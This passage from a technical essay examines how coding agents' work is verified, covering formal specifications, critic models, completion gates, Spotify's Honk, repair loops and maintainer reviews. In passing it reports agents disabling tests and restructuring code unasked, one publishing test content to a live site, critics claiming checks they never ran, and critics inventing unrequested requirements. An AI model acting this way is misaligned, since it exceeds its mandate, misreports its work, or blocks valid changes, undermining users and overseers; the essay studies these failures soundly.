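A specification can be even weaker than this. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of short coding problems, using the prompt from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition at all. For these, Dafny had checked things like whether the loops ended, but not whether the answers were right. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, which probably explains most of the omissions. The programs did well on ordinary tests, so most were correct, but the proofs provided very little of the evidence for that.

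Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every function to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of the system's 1,545 fully verified programs (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but some failures could come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. VeriContest's full set of checks examines the specification as well as the code, and only 535 of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests also passed those checks, so a correct program can have a bad specification.

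A specification can also be a wrong translation of the request. "If a link has expired, the site refuses it" should become "expired ⇒ refused". If the author writes "expired ∧ refused" instead, the specification requires every link to be expired, so no program can satisfy it for a link that hasn't expired. Sosso and colleagues found this mistake in 15 of CLEVER's reference specifications.

A proof fails if the specification is impossible to meet, but it can succeed if the specification is wrong in other ways. Claude proved code correct against 34 of CLEVER's flawed references. If the confusion of seconds and minutes got into the formal rule for reset links, an agent could prove the code correct even though every link expired after 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes.

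Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of their successful results and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were badly translated.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the network, the disk and the verifier itself. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what happens when these are wrong. They studied three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi (which has nothing to do with the specification tracker of the same name). They found 16 bugs:

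| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before writing the new version, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification or assertions | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition just before it, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
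| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The other specification bug resembles a failure of C4, the condition that a link works only once. IronFleet's servers detected repeated requests and executed each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they hadn't meant to guarantee this behavior, so experts disagreed about what the specification should cover.

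The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules that keep the servers consistent, but found none. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year of reports. Those systems have more features and far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but proof seems to have protected the parts it covered.

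Tests can cover much of the rest. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that duplicate network messages, interrupt disk writes and give the verifier bad programs. These tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Checking a formal specification

One way to check a postcondition is to turn it into a program and try it on outputs that are known to be right or wrong, as VeriContest does. For the sorting function, the input might be [3, 1, 3]:

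| Output | Correct? | "In order" | "In order, same distinct values" | "In order, same multiset" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 3] | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The wrong outputs reveal more about the three specifications than the right output does, since all three accept the right one. This method can miss a requirement that none of the examples involve.

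A developer can also mutate the code, as in mutation testing, and run the proof instead of the tests. If the proof still succeeds after the developer removes the line that marks a link as used, the specification doesn't require single use. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with a tool that disables pieces of code at random. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another to reproduce their seven-line change. A failed proof is weaker evidence that the specification is good, because the mutation may only have broken an invariant that the proof relied on.

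A third method is to have two authors formalize the same request separately and try to prove their versions equivalent. If one version allows a link at exactly 30 minutes and the other doesn't, the proof will fail and a person can choose which version is right. Sosso and colleagues found that such comparisons exposed most of CLEVER's bad references, while trying to prove code against the references exposed only about half.

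The comparison can reject valid specifications and accept faulty ones. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the agent's specification differed from a sound reference because the English allowed both readings. Two specifications can also share a mistake, and CLEVER's rules treat any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent. Vero therefore lets agents submit a proof that no program can satisfy a specification, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

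### What to prove in the password reset

The rule for links, which covers C4 and C5, is a good candidate for proof, because it depends only on a few stored values and the time. The other conditions depend more on things outside the code:

| Condition | Suitable for proof? | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the email arrives | No | The mail service decides |
| C2: the link opens a working form | Mostly no | How browsers display and submit the form |
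| C3: only the new password logs in | Partly | Other ways of logging in, such as an old mobile app |
| C4: the link works once | Yes | Whether the database saves each use and handles two at once |
| C5: the link expires | Yes | Whether the server's clock is right |
| C6: unregistered addresses get the same response | Partly | Differences in response time |

Even C4 needs an end-to-end test. If the proof assumed that changing the copy of a link in memory also changed the database, the verifier would accept the version of `markLinkUsed` that never saves its change, and the link would work twice.

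Proofs are also long. In Vero, GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per repository. The verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to read all of it, but a person does have to read the specification. Later changes to the code can break the proof. An agent may also choose code that is easy to verify over code that runs fast. In five of the attempts that Ye and colleagues examined, the agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications.

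*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement over whether proof is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Agents that write their own proofs may make it practical for more projects, but proving a whole website correct would still be a poor use of effort for most companies. The company could instead put the rule for links in one small function that doesn't use the database or the network, have an agent prove that function correct, and test the rest of the website.

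## Having a separate agent check the work

A developer can write good tests and a browser script for the password reset, but something still has to run them, read the results and decide whether the agent may stop. The harness can leave this to the agent that built the feature, or it can use a critic, a separate model that starts in a fresh context, checks the work and returns its findings. A critic hasn't read the reasoning behind the builder's assumptions, so it may check them. But it is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the builder, as well as new ones.

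### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 designs that differ in when the checking happens and who does it:

1. In two designs, the opening instructions tell the agent to run the finished product the way its user would, instead of just rereading the code.
2. In three, the harness sends up to four reminders during the work, telling the agent to run what it has changed.
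3. Eight are completion gates. When the agent tries to stop, the harness sends it back once, either with a request to check its work or with a message that the task isn't complete.
4. In four, a critic reviews the work before the harness accepts it. If the critic objects, the agent gets the findings and one chance to revise, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

Seven models from five Chinese companies tried each design on about 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with three runs per task. Terminal-Bench tasks are command-line jobs such as setting up a web server or speeding up a database query. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how much each group of designs changed these averages, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the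 cost without added checks.

| Where the check happens | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during work | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for gates that reject | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject |
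| Critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Critics gave the largest average gains at a modest cost. They were cheap partly because the critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs less than a quarter as much as output from the study's most expensive coding models.

The gates that reject completion do so without running any check. They send the agent the same message whether its work is right or wrong, saying that an automated check has found the task incomplete. Agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps after receiving it as a user message, and usually changed files again. This repaired some real faults, but extra work can also do damage. After a gentler request to recheck its work, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a website by publishing test content to it, left the content there and failed the task.

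Some models got worse even where the average improved. Accuracy fell in 27 of the 112 combinations of a completion gate, a model and a benchmark, and in 5 of the 56 combinations with a critic. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench with a gate that prompted it to run and check its work. The largest loss with a critic was 3.4 points, for both DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Each model had only about 90 runs per design on each benchmark, so a single run changes accuracy by about a point, and a 3.4-point loss could easily be chance.

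Much of the critics' advantage on SWE-bench Verified also comes from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from critics. The other six models gained an average of 1.9 to 4.8 points. The best rejection gate raised those six models' accuracy more, by an average of 6.7 points, but at a much higher cost.

The study used one model as the critic throughout, so it can't separate the benefit of a fresh context from that of a second model, and it doesn't show how much a stronger critic would help. Also having each coding model review its own work in a fresh context would be useful.

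### What the critic sees and where it starts

The critic always received the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs it also received a transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions. Zhang and colleagues also varied how the critic drew up its checklist. A "task-first" critic lists the requirements and looks for ways a plausible solution could still be wrong. A "claim-guided" critic does the same and also goes through the changes and the agent's statements, trying to disprove each one. For example, if the agent wrote "links are single-use" in a commit message, the claim-guided critic would add that claim to its checklist.

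| What the critic sees | How it starts | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task and changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Transcript as well | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Transcript as well | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The best design on Terminal-Bench was the worst of the four on SWE-bench Verified. Reading the transcript also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default, which seems sensible because the transcript didn't help consistently. The critic may sometimes pick up the builder's misreading from the transcript along with the useful details.

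The pattern was similar on 18 visual tasks, such as building a game or an interactive chart. Human raters compared pairs of results without knowing which had been reviewed. Reviewed work won 21.2 percentage points more of the comparisons than it lost when claim-guided critics saw only the task and the changes, and 13.2 points more when they also saw the transcript. Most of the benefit came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Without it, the differences were about 11 and 4 points.

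In every design, the critic could run the software and was instructed to base its verdict on results it had observed. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern to find dates in log lines that also contained an IP address. It tested the pattern and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, found that the pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern. In another task, the critic correctly reported that some cleanup code didn't finish after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could fix the fault. A harness needs to leave time for repairs as well as review.

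### A review record for C4

The critic returns its verdict in a fixed format, with feedback for the agent and a checklist that gives the evidence for each requirement. Suppose it reviews the password reset in which `markLinkUsed` never saves its change to the database. A sound record for C4, the condition that a link fails on second use, might be:

```
{
  "commit": "8c41f2e",
  "done": false,
  "checklist": [{
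    "requirement": "C4: the link fails on second use",
    "met": false,
    "evidence": [
      "Ran a scratch copy of the site with its own database",
      "9:00 Requested one link for ana@example.com",
      "9:05 Set 'lantern-58' with it: accepted, and it logs in",
      "9:06 Set 'willow-73' with it: accepted, and it logs in",
      "Expected at 9:06: refused, and 'lantern-58' still logs in"
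    ]
  }],
  "unverified": ["Two uses of the link at the same moment"],
  "feedback": "A used link can set another password. After the
    first use, the database still has no time of use for the link."
}
```

The commit and the list of unverified points are additions to Zhang and colleagues' format. The step at 9:05 confirms that the link works once. The feedback describes the symptom and where it appears, but leaves the repair to the agent.

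The critic tested a scratch copy because its instructions forbid it from changing the work under review. It can set passwords freely on the copy, something GSD's short commands couldn't do.

A record that contained only "Single use is implemented correctly in `markLinkUsed.ts`" would be nearly worthless, because the faulty code also looks correct. Critics can claim to have made checks they didn't, as the reviewers in OverclaimBench did, so their records also need evidence from the harness's log.

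### Completion checks in current tools

Current coding tools include some of these checks. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, an online guide, describes several for Claude Code. With the `/goal` command, the developer sets a condition, and the agent continues until a separate evaluator, which checks after each turn, finds that the condition holds. A stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, can keep the agent working until the tests pass. Unlike the rejection gates in Zhang and colleagues' study, this hook blocks the agent only when a test has failed, and the agent still needs a way to dispute a test that is wrong.

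Spotify uses similar checks on a large scale. Its agent, Honk, does maintenance on thousands of software components, such as moving them to a newer version of a library. Spotify introduced Honk in *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) and explains how it checks the agent's work in *Background Coding Agents*.

Honk has one tool for checking its changes and no information about how that tool works. The harness picks the verifiers behind the tool to suit each component. If it finds a `pom.xml` file, for instance, it uses the verifier for Maven, a program that builds Java software. The verifiers format, build and test the code, and many return only the relevant error messages, which keeps long logs out of the agent's context. The harness also runs all of them before Honk opens a pull request. If one fails, Honk doesn't open the pull request and the user gets an error message.

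Spotify then added a judge, a language model that ran after the other verifiers and compared the changes with the original request. The company added it mainly because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests. The judge vetoed about a quarter of the thousands of sessions it checked, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so it's unclear how many of the vetoes were justified.

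By March 2026 Spotify had removed the judge. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), the team found it too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and newer models did well enough with verification steps in their prompts. The early judge raised Honk's success rate from 20–30% to about 80%, according to a summary of a Spotify talk in ZenML's database of case studies, but this figure is second-hand. If it's roughly right, the judge helped earlier models a lot but got in the way of newer ones, so a team should measure its judge again whenever it changes the coding model or the judge's model.

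Spotify kept the builds and tests but moved them out of the agent's environment. Honk now sends its changes to a separate service, which runs the builds and returns the results. Honk opens a pull request only if the builds succeed. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* adds that these builds can run on several operating systems. InfoQ reports that Honk now reaches 1,000 merged pull requests in 10 days, and that half a year earlier this took three months.

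### How two checks combine

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, half of them working, 475 working changes and 150 broken ones passed the tests, so a passing change had a 76% chance of working. If we add a critic that passes 90% of working changes and 40% of broken ones, a change must pass both the tests and the critic.

The odds that a change works are the number of working changes divided by the number of broken ones. After the tests pass, they are 475/150, or about 3.2 to 1. If the critic also passes the change, they become:

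new odds = old odds × P(critic passes | works, tests passed) / P(critic passes | broken, tests passed)

If the two checks make independent errors, the critic passes 40% of the 150 broken changes that the tests missed. But those changes may be hard for the critic too, perhaps because it misreads the specification in the same way. Suppose it passes 80% of them:

| | Working changes that pass both | Broken changes that pass both | Chance that a change that passes works |
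|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 427.5 | 60 | 88% |
| Shared errors | 427.5 | 120 | 78% |

With shared errors, the critic adds only two points to the original 76%. Yet it could get the same score in both cases if someone tested it on all 500 broken changes, because it could wrongly approve 200 of them each time. Its average accuracy therefore doesn't show how much it adds, so the team needs to test it on broken changes that have already passed the other checks. The critic also rejects some working changes, so 72.5 of the 500 now fail at least one check, compared with 25 for the tests alone.

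In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well ten models could review agents' code. They collected wrong implementations that agents had submitted as finished, usually relying on their own tests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Each model did 2,180 reviews, covering every implementation. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No model's acceptance rate for correct implementations was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong ones.

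So assuming that a critic passes 80% of what the tests missed is not especially pessimistic. Approval from one of the seven lenient models would raise the original 76% to at most about 79%.

This seems to conflict with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, but the studies used different tasks and critics, and they measured different things. Cuadron and Gupta scored the reviewers' verdicts, while Zhang and colleagues scored the work after the agent had responded to the critic. If a critic wrongly objects to a correct change, the agent may waste some effort but still leave the change working. If the critic produces a real failing example, the agent can repair the fault. So a critic can be worth running for the faults it finds, even if its approval is weak evidence that none remain.

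### Why independent reviewers make the same mistakes

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without talking to each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

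*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote from the same specification. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Many programs needed to calculate the smallest circle containing three radar points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

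Combining programs still helped. When the researchers formed every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very bad program had produced more than half of all the failures, and voting could easily overrule it. In the worst groups, 419 failures remained because at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same inputs. A vote among three critics would have the same limitation, because it can overrule one critic's mistake but not a misreading that two of them share.

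Having separate companies write and check the software doesn't guarantee independence. An established standard for independent verification requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two companies can meet this standard and still license the same model. It also cites research that found that different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. It recommends measuring independence for each pair of models.

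Two programs can also fail on the same input for different reasons. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), manual inspection is still the most reliable way to tell whether failures have the same cause. If both checks passed 50 faulty changes, a team could read them and look for a common misreading.

Varying the source of the check probably helps more than varying the model that performs it. In Sion and April's experiment, tests written by another company's model caught no more faults than the builder's own tests. In the Wisconsin study, four audits by agents missed the eleven useless options in `less`. For the password reset, the company could combine a proof of the rule for links, an end-to-end test with a real mailbox, and a critic that looks for missing conditions.

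### False alarms

Some critics reject a lot of correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 reviewers on modules of hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Individual reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and the larger or more deliberate models weren't reliably better. Most of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers erred in the opposite direction, so a critic's error rates on one kind of code may not carry over to another.

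The hardware reviewers misunderstood the language's rules, objected to legal but unfamiliar constructions, and invented requirements about timing or coding style. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists similar reasons for rejecting ordinary software, including complaints about speed or readability that have no basis in the requirements. In the password reset, a critic might object that the code accepts new passwords without a special character, though nobody asked for that rule. The harness can filter out many such objections by requiring the critic to name a condition and show a run that breaks it. Suggestions that fall outside the conditions can go to a person.

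Adding critics increases false alarms if any one of them can block the work. If four critics each wrongly reject 10% of working changes and their errors are independent, about 34% of working changes will get at least one objection (1 − 0.9⁴).

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much harm false alarms do. They gave agents 20 consecutive requests on the same project and checked each result with hidden tests. When the tests failed, they told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. They also rejected some correct submissions at random. About 98% of the resulting repair attempts left the code working. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the checks.

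Those agents could keep working after a false alarm. False alarms can do more harm when the number of repair attempts is small and fixed, as happened when Liang and colleagues' browser tester used up attempts on code that worked.

### Repairs that introduce new faults

Fixing one condition can break another. If the agent fixes C4 by deleting every used link from the database, the code that displays "This link has already been used" may crash because it can no longer find the link. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, adding a repair after each failed request increased the share of completed projects from 51% to 59% on average. But it also raised the share of projects in which a previously passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

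Agents fix some of these new faults in later rounds. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repeated repairs to code that configures servers and networks. Of 2,639 cases in which a repair made a passing check fail, the agent later fixed 967 (36.6%), usually in the next round. The rest stayed broken, so the harness should rerun every check after each repair.

Precise findings help keep repairs small. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that a report that pointed to a specific location often led to steady progress, while a vague one led agents to edit several files and then spend later rounds undoing the side effects. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed.

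### When to stop repeating the review

Each round of review and repair has two effects. Let q be the share of changes that work before the round. The critic detects a broken change with probability t, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. The critic wrongly objects to a working change with probability f, and the agent's attempt to "repair" it breaks it with probability d. The share of working changes then rises by

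(1 − q)tr − qfd

so another round helps only if the first term is larger than the second.

Suppose 76% of the changes work and the critic from the earlier example detects 60% of the broken ones. The agent repairs half of those, the critic flags 10% of the working changes as broken, and a tenth of the needless repairs break something. The round raises the share of working changes by 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 7.2 points and lowers it by 0.76 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 points. After several rounds, perhaps 95% of the changes work, and the critic usually misses the remaining faults. If it detects only 20% of them, another round adds 0.5 points and takes away almost a full point. With the 2% damage rate that Cuadron and Gupta measured, the round would still help slightly, though perhaps not enough to justify its cost.

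The available experiments mostly find that the benefit fades after a few rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that, across several repair tools and models, most of the possible gains came in the first three or four steps. Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told two models that verification had failed. The models had repaired 30% of their mistakes after one round and 54% to 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points.

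Zhang and colleagues tried more rounds and more critics on Terminal-Bench:

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The second round accounted for most of the gain from repeating the review. It raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Four critics were cheaper than four rounds because the agent received all their findings together and revised its work once.

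A repair loop can also make results worse if conditions change. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports that in a deliberately difficult test, the share of valid results rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds of repair. The researchers then introduced a mismatch in the prompt, and by the sixth round only 12% were valid. Always running six rounds would have ruined most of the good results, so a harness should save every version and be able to return to the best one.

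*Does Fixing Break Security?* suggests stopping when the share of passing checks has grown by less than half a percentage point in each of two consecutive rounds. That rule suits a project with hundreds of checks, but the password reset has only six conditions, so each is worth about 17 points. A simpler rule for the reset would be to stop once every condition passes on the same commit. If the same condition fails after two repairs, or any condition still fails after four rounds, the harness should give the record to a person.

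Each new review or test attempt gives an unrepaired fault another chance to pass. A critic that remembers its earlier objection should be less likely to miss the fault, and Zhang and colleagues gave their critic its previous checklist in later rounds. If a test saved for the end fails and leads to another repair, it is no longer a fresh final check.

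## What human reviewers find in code that passes its tests

Once a change passes the tests and the critic finds no more problems, a maintainer usually decides whether to merge it. Maintainers know the rest of the project and will have to look after the new code, so they turn down many changes that passed every test. They also approve some changes that don't work, and merge or close others without reading them closely.

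### A blind review of 296 pull requests

In March 2026 METR published a study comparing test results with maintainers' reviews. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

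The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come toward being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a patch came from a person or a model.

The researchers also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 32 of them (68%). Yet they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections must have concerned final details that maintainers disagree about.

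### Allowing for strict reviewers

A maintainer who rejects a third of the human patches will also reject some good patches by agents. METR therefore divided each model's result by the result for people:

adjusted rate = merge rate for the model / merge rate for human patches

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%.

The adjusted rate is the true share of mergeable patches if maintainers approve 68% of the mergeable ones and none of the others. If they also approved 10% of the patches they should have rejected, a merge rate of 34% would mean that only (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, were mergeable. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from just 47 patches. Its 95% range is about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

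On average, the models' scores on the benchmark's tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The maintainers approved about 40 of every 100 patches that passed the tests, or about 58 after adjusting for how they treated human-written patches. METR says that roughly half of the patches that passed would not be merged, even after the adjustment. The average share is slightly lower, at around 42%, but it varied between models.

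METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This could be unfair to the agents, since OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. But when maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems, they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

### Which rejections mean that the feature is broken

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the software fails. METR asked maintainers to choose between three reasons, which would look like this in the password reset:

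| Reason for rejection | Example | Does the software work? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | A used link can set another password | No |
| Breaks other code | Links work, but a change to the table of users stops new customers from signing up | The reset does, but the site doesn't |
| Code quality | The 30-minute limit appears as a separate number in three files | Yes, for now |

The quality fault in the last row could turn into a functional one. If the company later shortens the limit to 15 minutes, a developer may change two of the numbers and overlook the third.

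METR's text doesn't give numbers for the share of rejections in each group, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of them. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, discussing the results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), observed that maintainers rarely complained about damage to other code.

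Earlier work on the same benchmark suggests, as a rough guess, that broken features explain a third or less of the rejections in METR's study. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that 11% of the patches that passed were wrong, and the stronger tests in SWE-ABS rejected nearly 20%, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about 60%. The guess assumes that METR's sample was similar, but the studies used different agents, and Wang and colleagues thought that their figure could be much too low. Still, the rejections don't show that half of the patches that passed didn't work.

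The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only because they were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

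### Limits of the comparison

The agents got one attempt each and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor would normally revise the patch in response to objections and resubmit it. The 47 human patches had already been accepted into their projects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were unable to write mergeable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

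The review also differed from a normal one in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Maintainers had no continuous integration results to consult, although METR told them the patches had passed an automatic grader. They could have recognized some of the human patches, or guessed from the style that a model had written others. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents.

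The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers varied widely by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the difference between them might come from the projects or just from the reviewers' standards.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the gap appeared to narrow. Together, these results are very weak evidence that agents improve more slowly by maintainers' standards than by the tests.

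### The harder tasks in METR's earlier study

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects, a JavaScript library called stdlib and a Python testing tool called Hypothesis. The model passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

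Only four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. One also had incorrect core functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the issues.

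It's tempting to compare the two results and conclude that agents went from zero to about half within a year. But the studies differ in almost every way that matters:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the human fix | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Reviewers | METR's researchers | Maintainers of the projects |
| Reviewers knew an agent wrote the patch | Yes | METR didn't tell them |
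| Patch needed good tests | Yes | No |
| Models | One | Five |

A 500-line change has many more places where it can break a project's conventions than a 17-line one. In the first study, one missing piece of documentation was also enough for a patch to count as not mergeable. The password reset, with its page, table, email and tests, is closer in size to the tasks in the 2025 study.

### Evidence from newer models

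No one appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. The closest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write, each spending over 40 hours per task. The maintainers turned their standards into a list of criteria and marked as "blockers" those that code must meet before they would merge it.

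A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|
| All 150 | 51.8% |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% |

These scores are not merge rates. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 51.8% of the model's attempts at the full set cleared every blocker, and the real share is probably higher. On the hardest 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models may do considerably better.

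In one task, a project wanted every warning to go through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but a maintainer may object to the code. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go there.

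This benchmark can't replace a replication. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria but don't review each patch; programs and language models do the grading. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results for a revised version, but they come from Cognition's leaderboard, not from tests Epoch AI ran.

### Faults that reviewers let through

METR's results show how often maintainers reject patches that pass their tests, but not how often they approve broken ones. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know which patches are broken.

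*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They varied how complex the code was and whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

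This makes it risky to rely on a reviewer to catch what the tests missed, because tests also leave the most combinations untried in complex code. A reviewer may easily approve the version of `markLinkUsed` that never saves its change if it is submitted with 600 other new lines.

The lack of an effect from the label is harder to square with what reviewers report about themselves. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and asked each the same questions about human and AI pull requests:

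| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Treats their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

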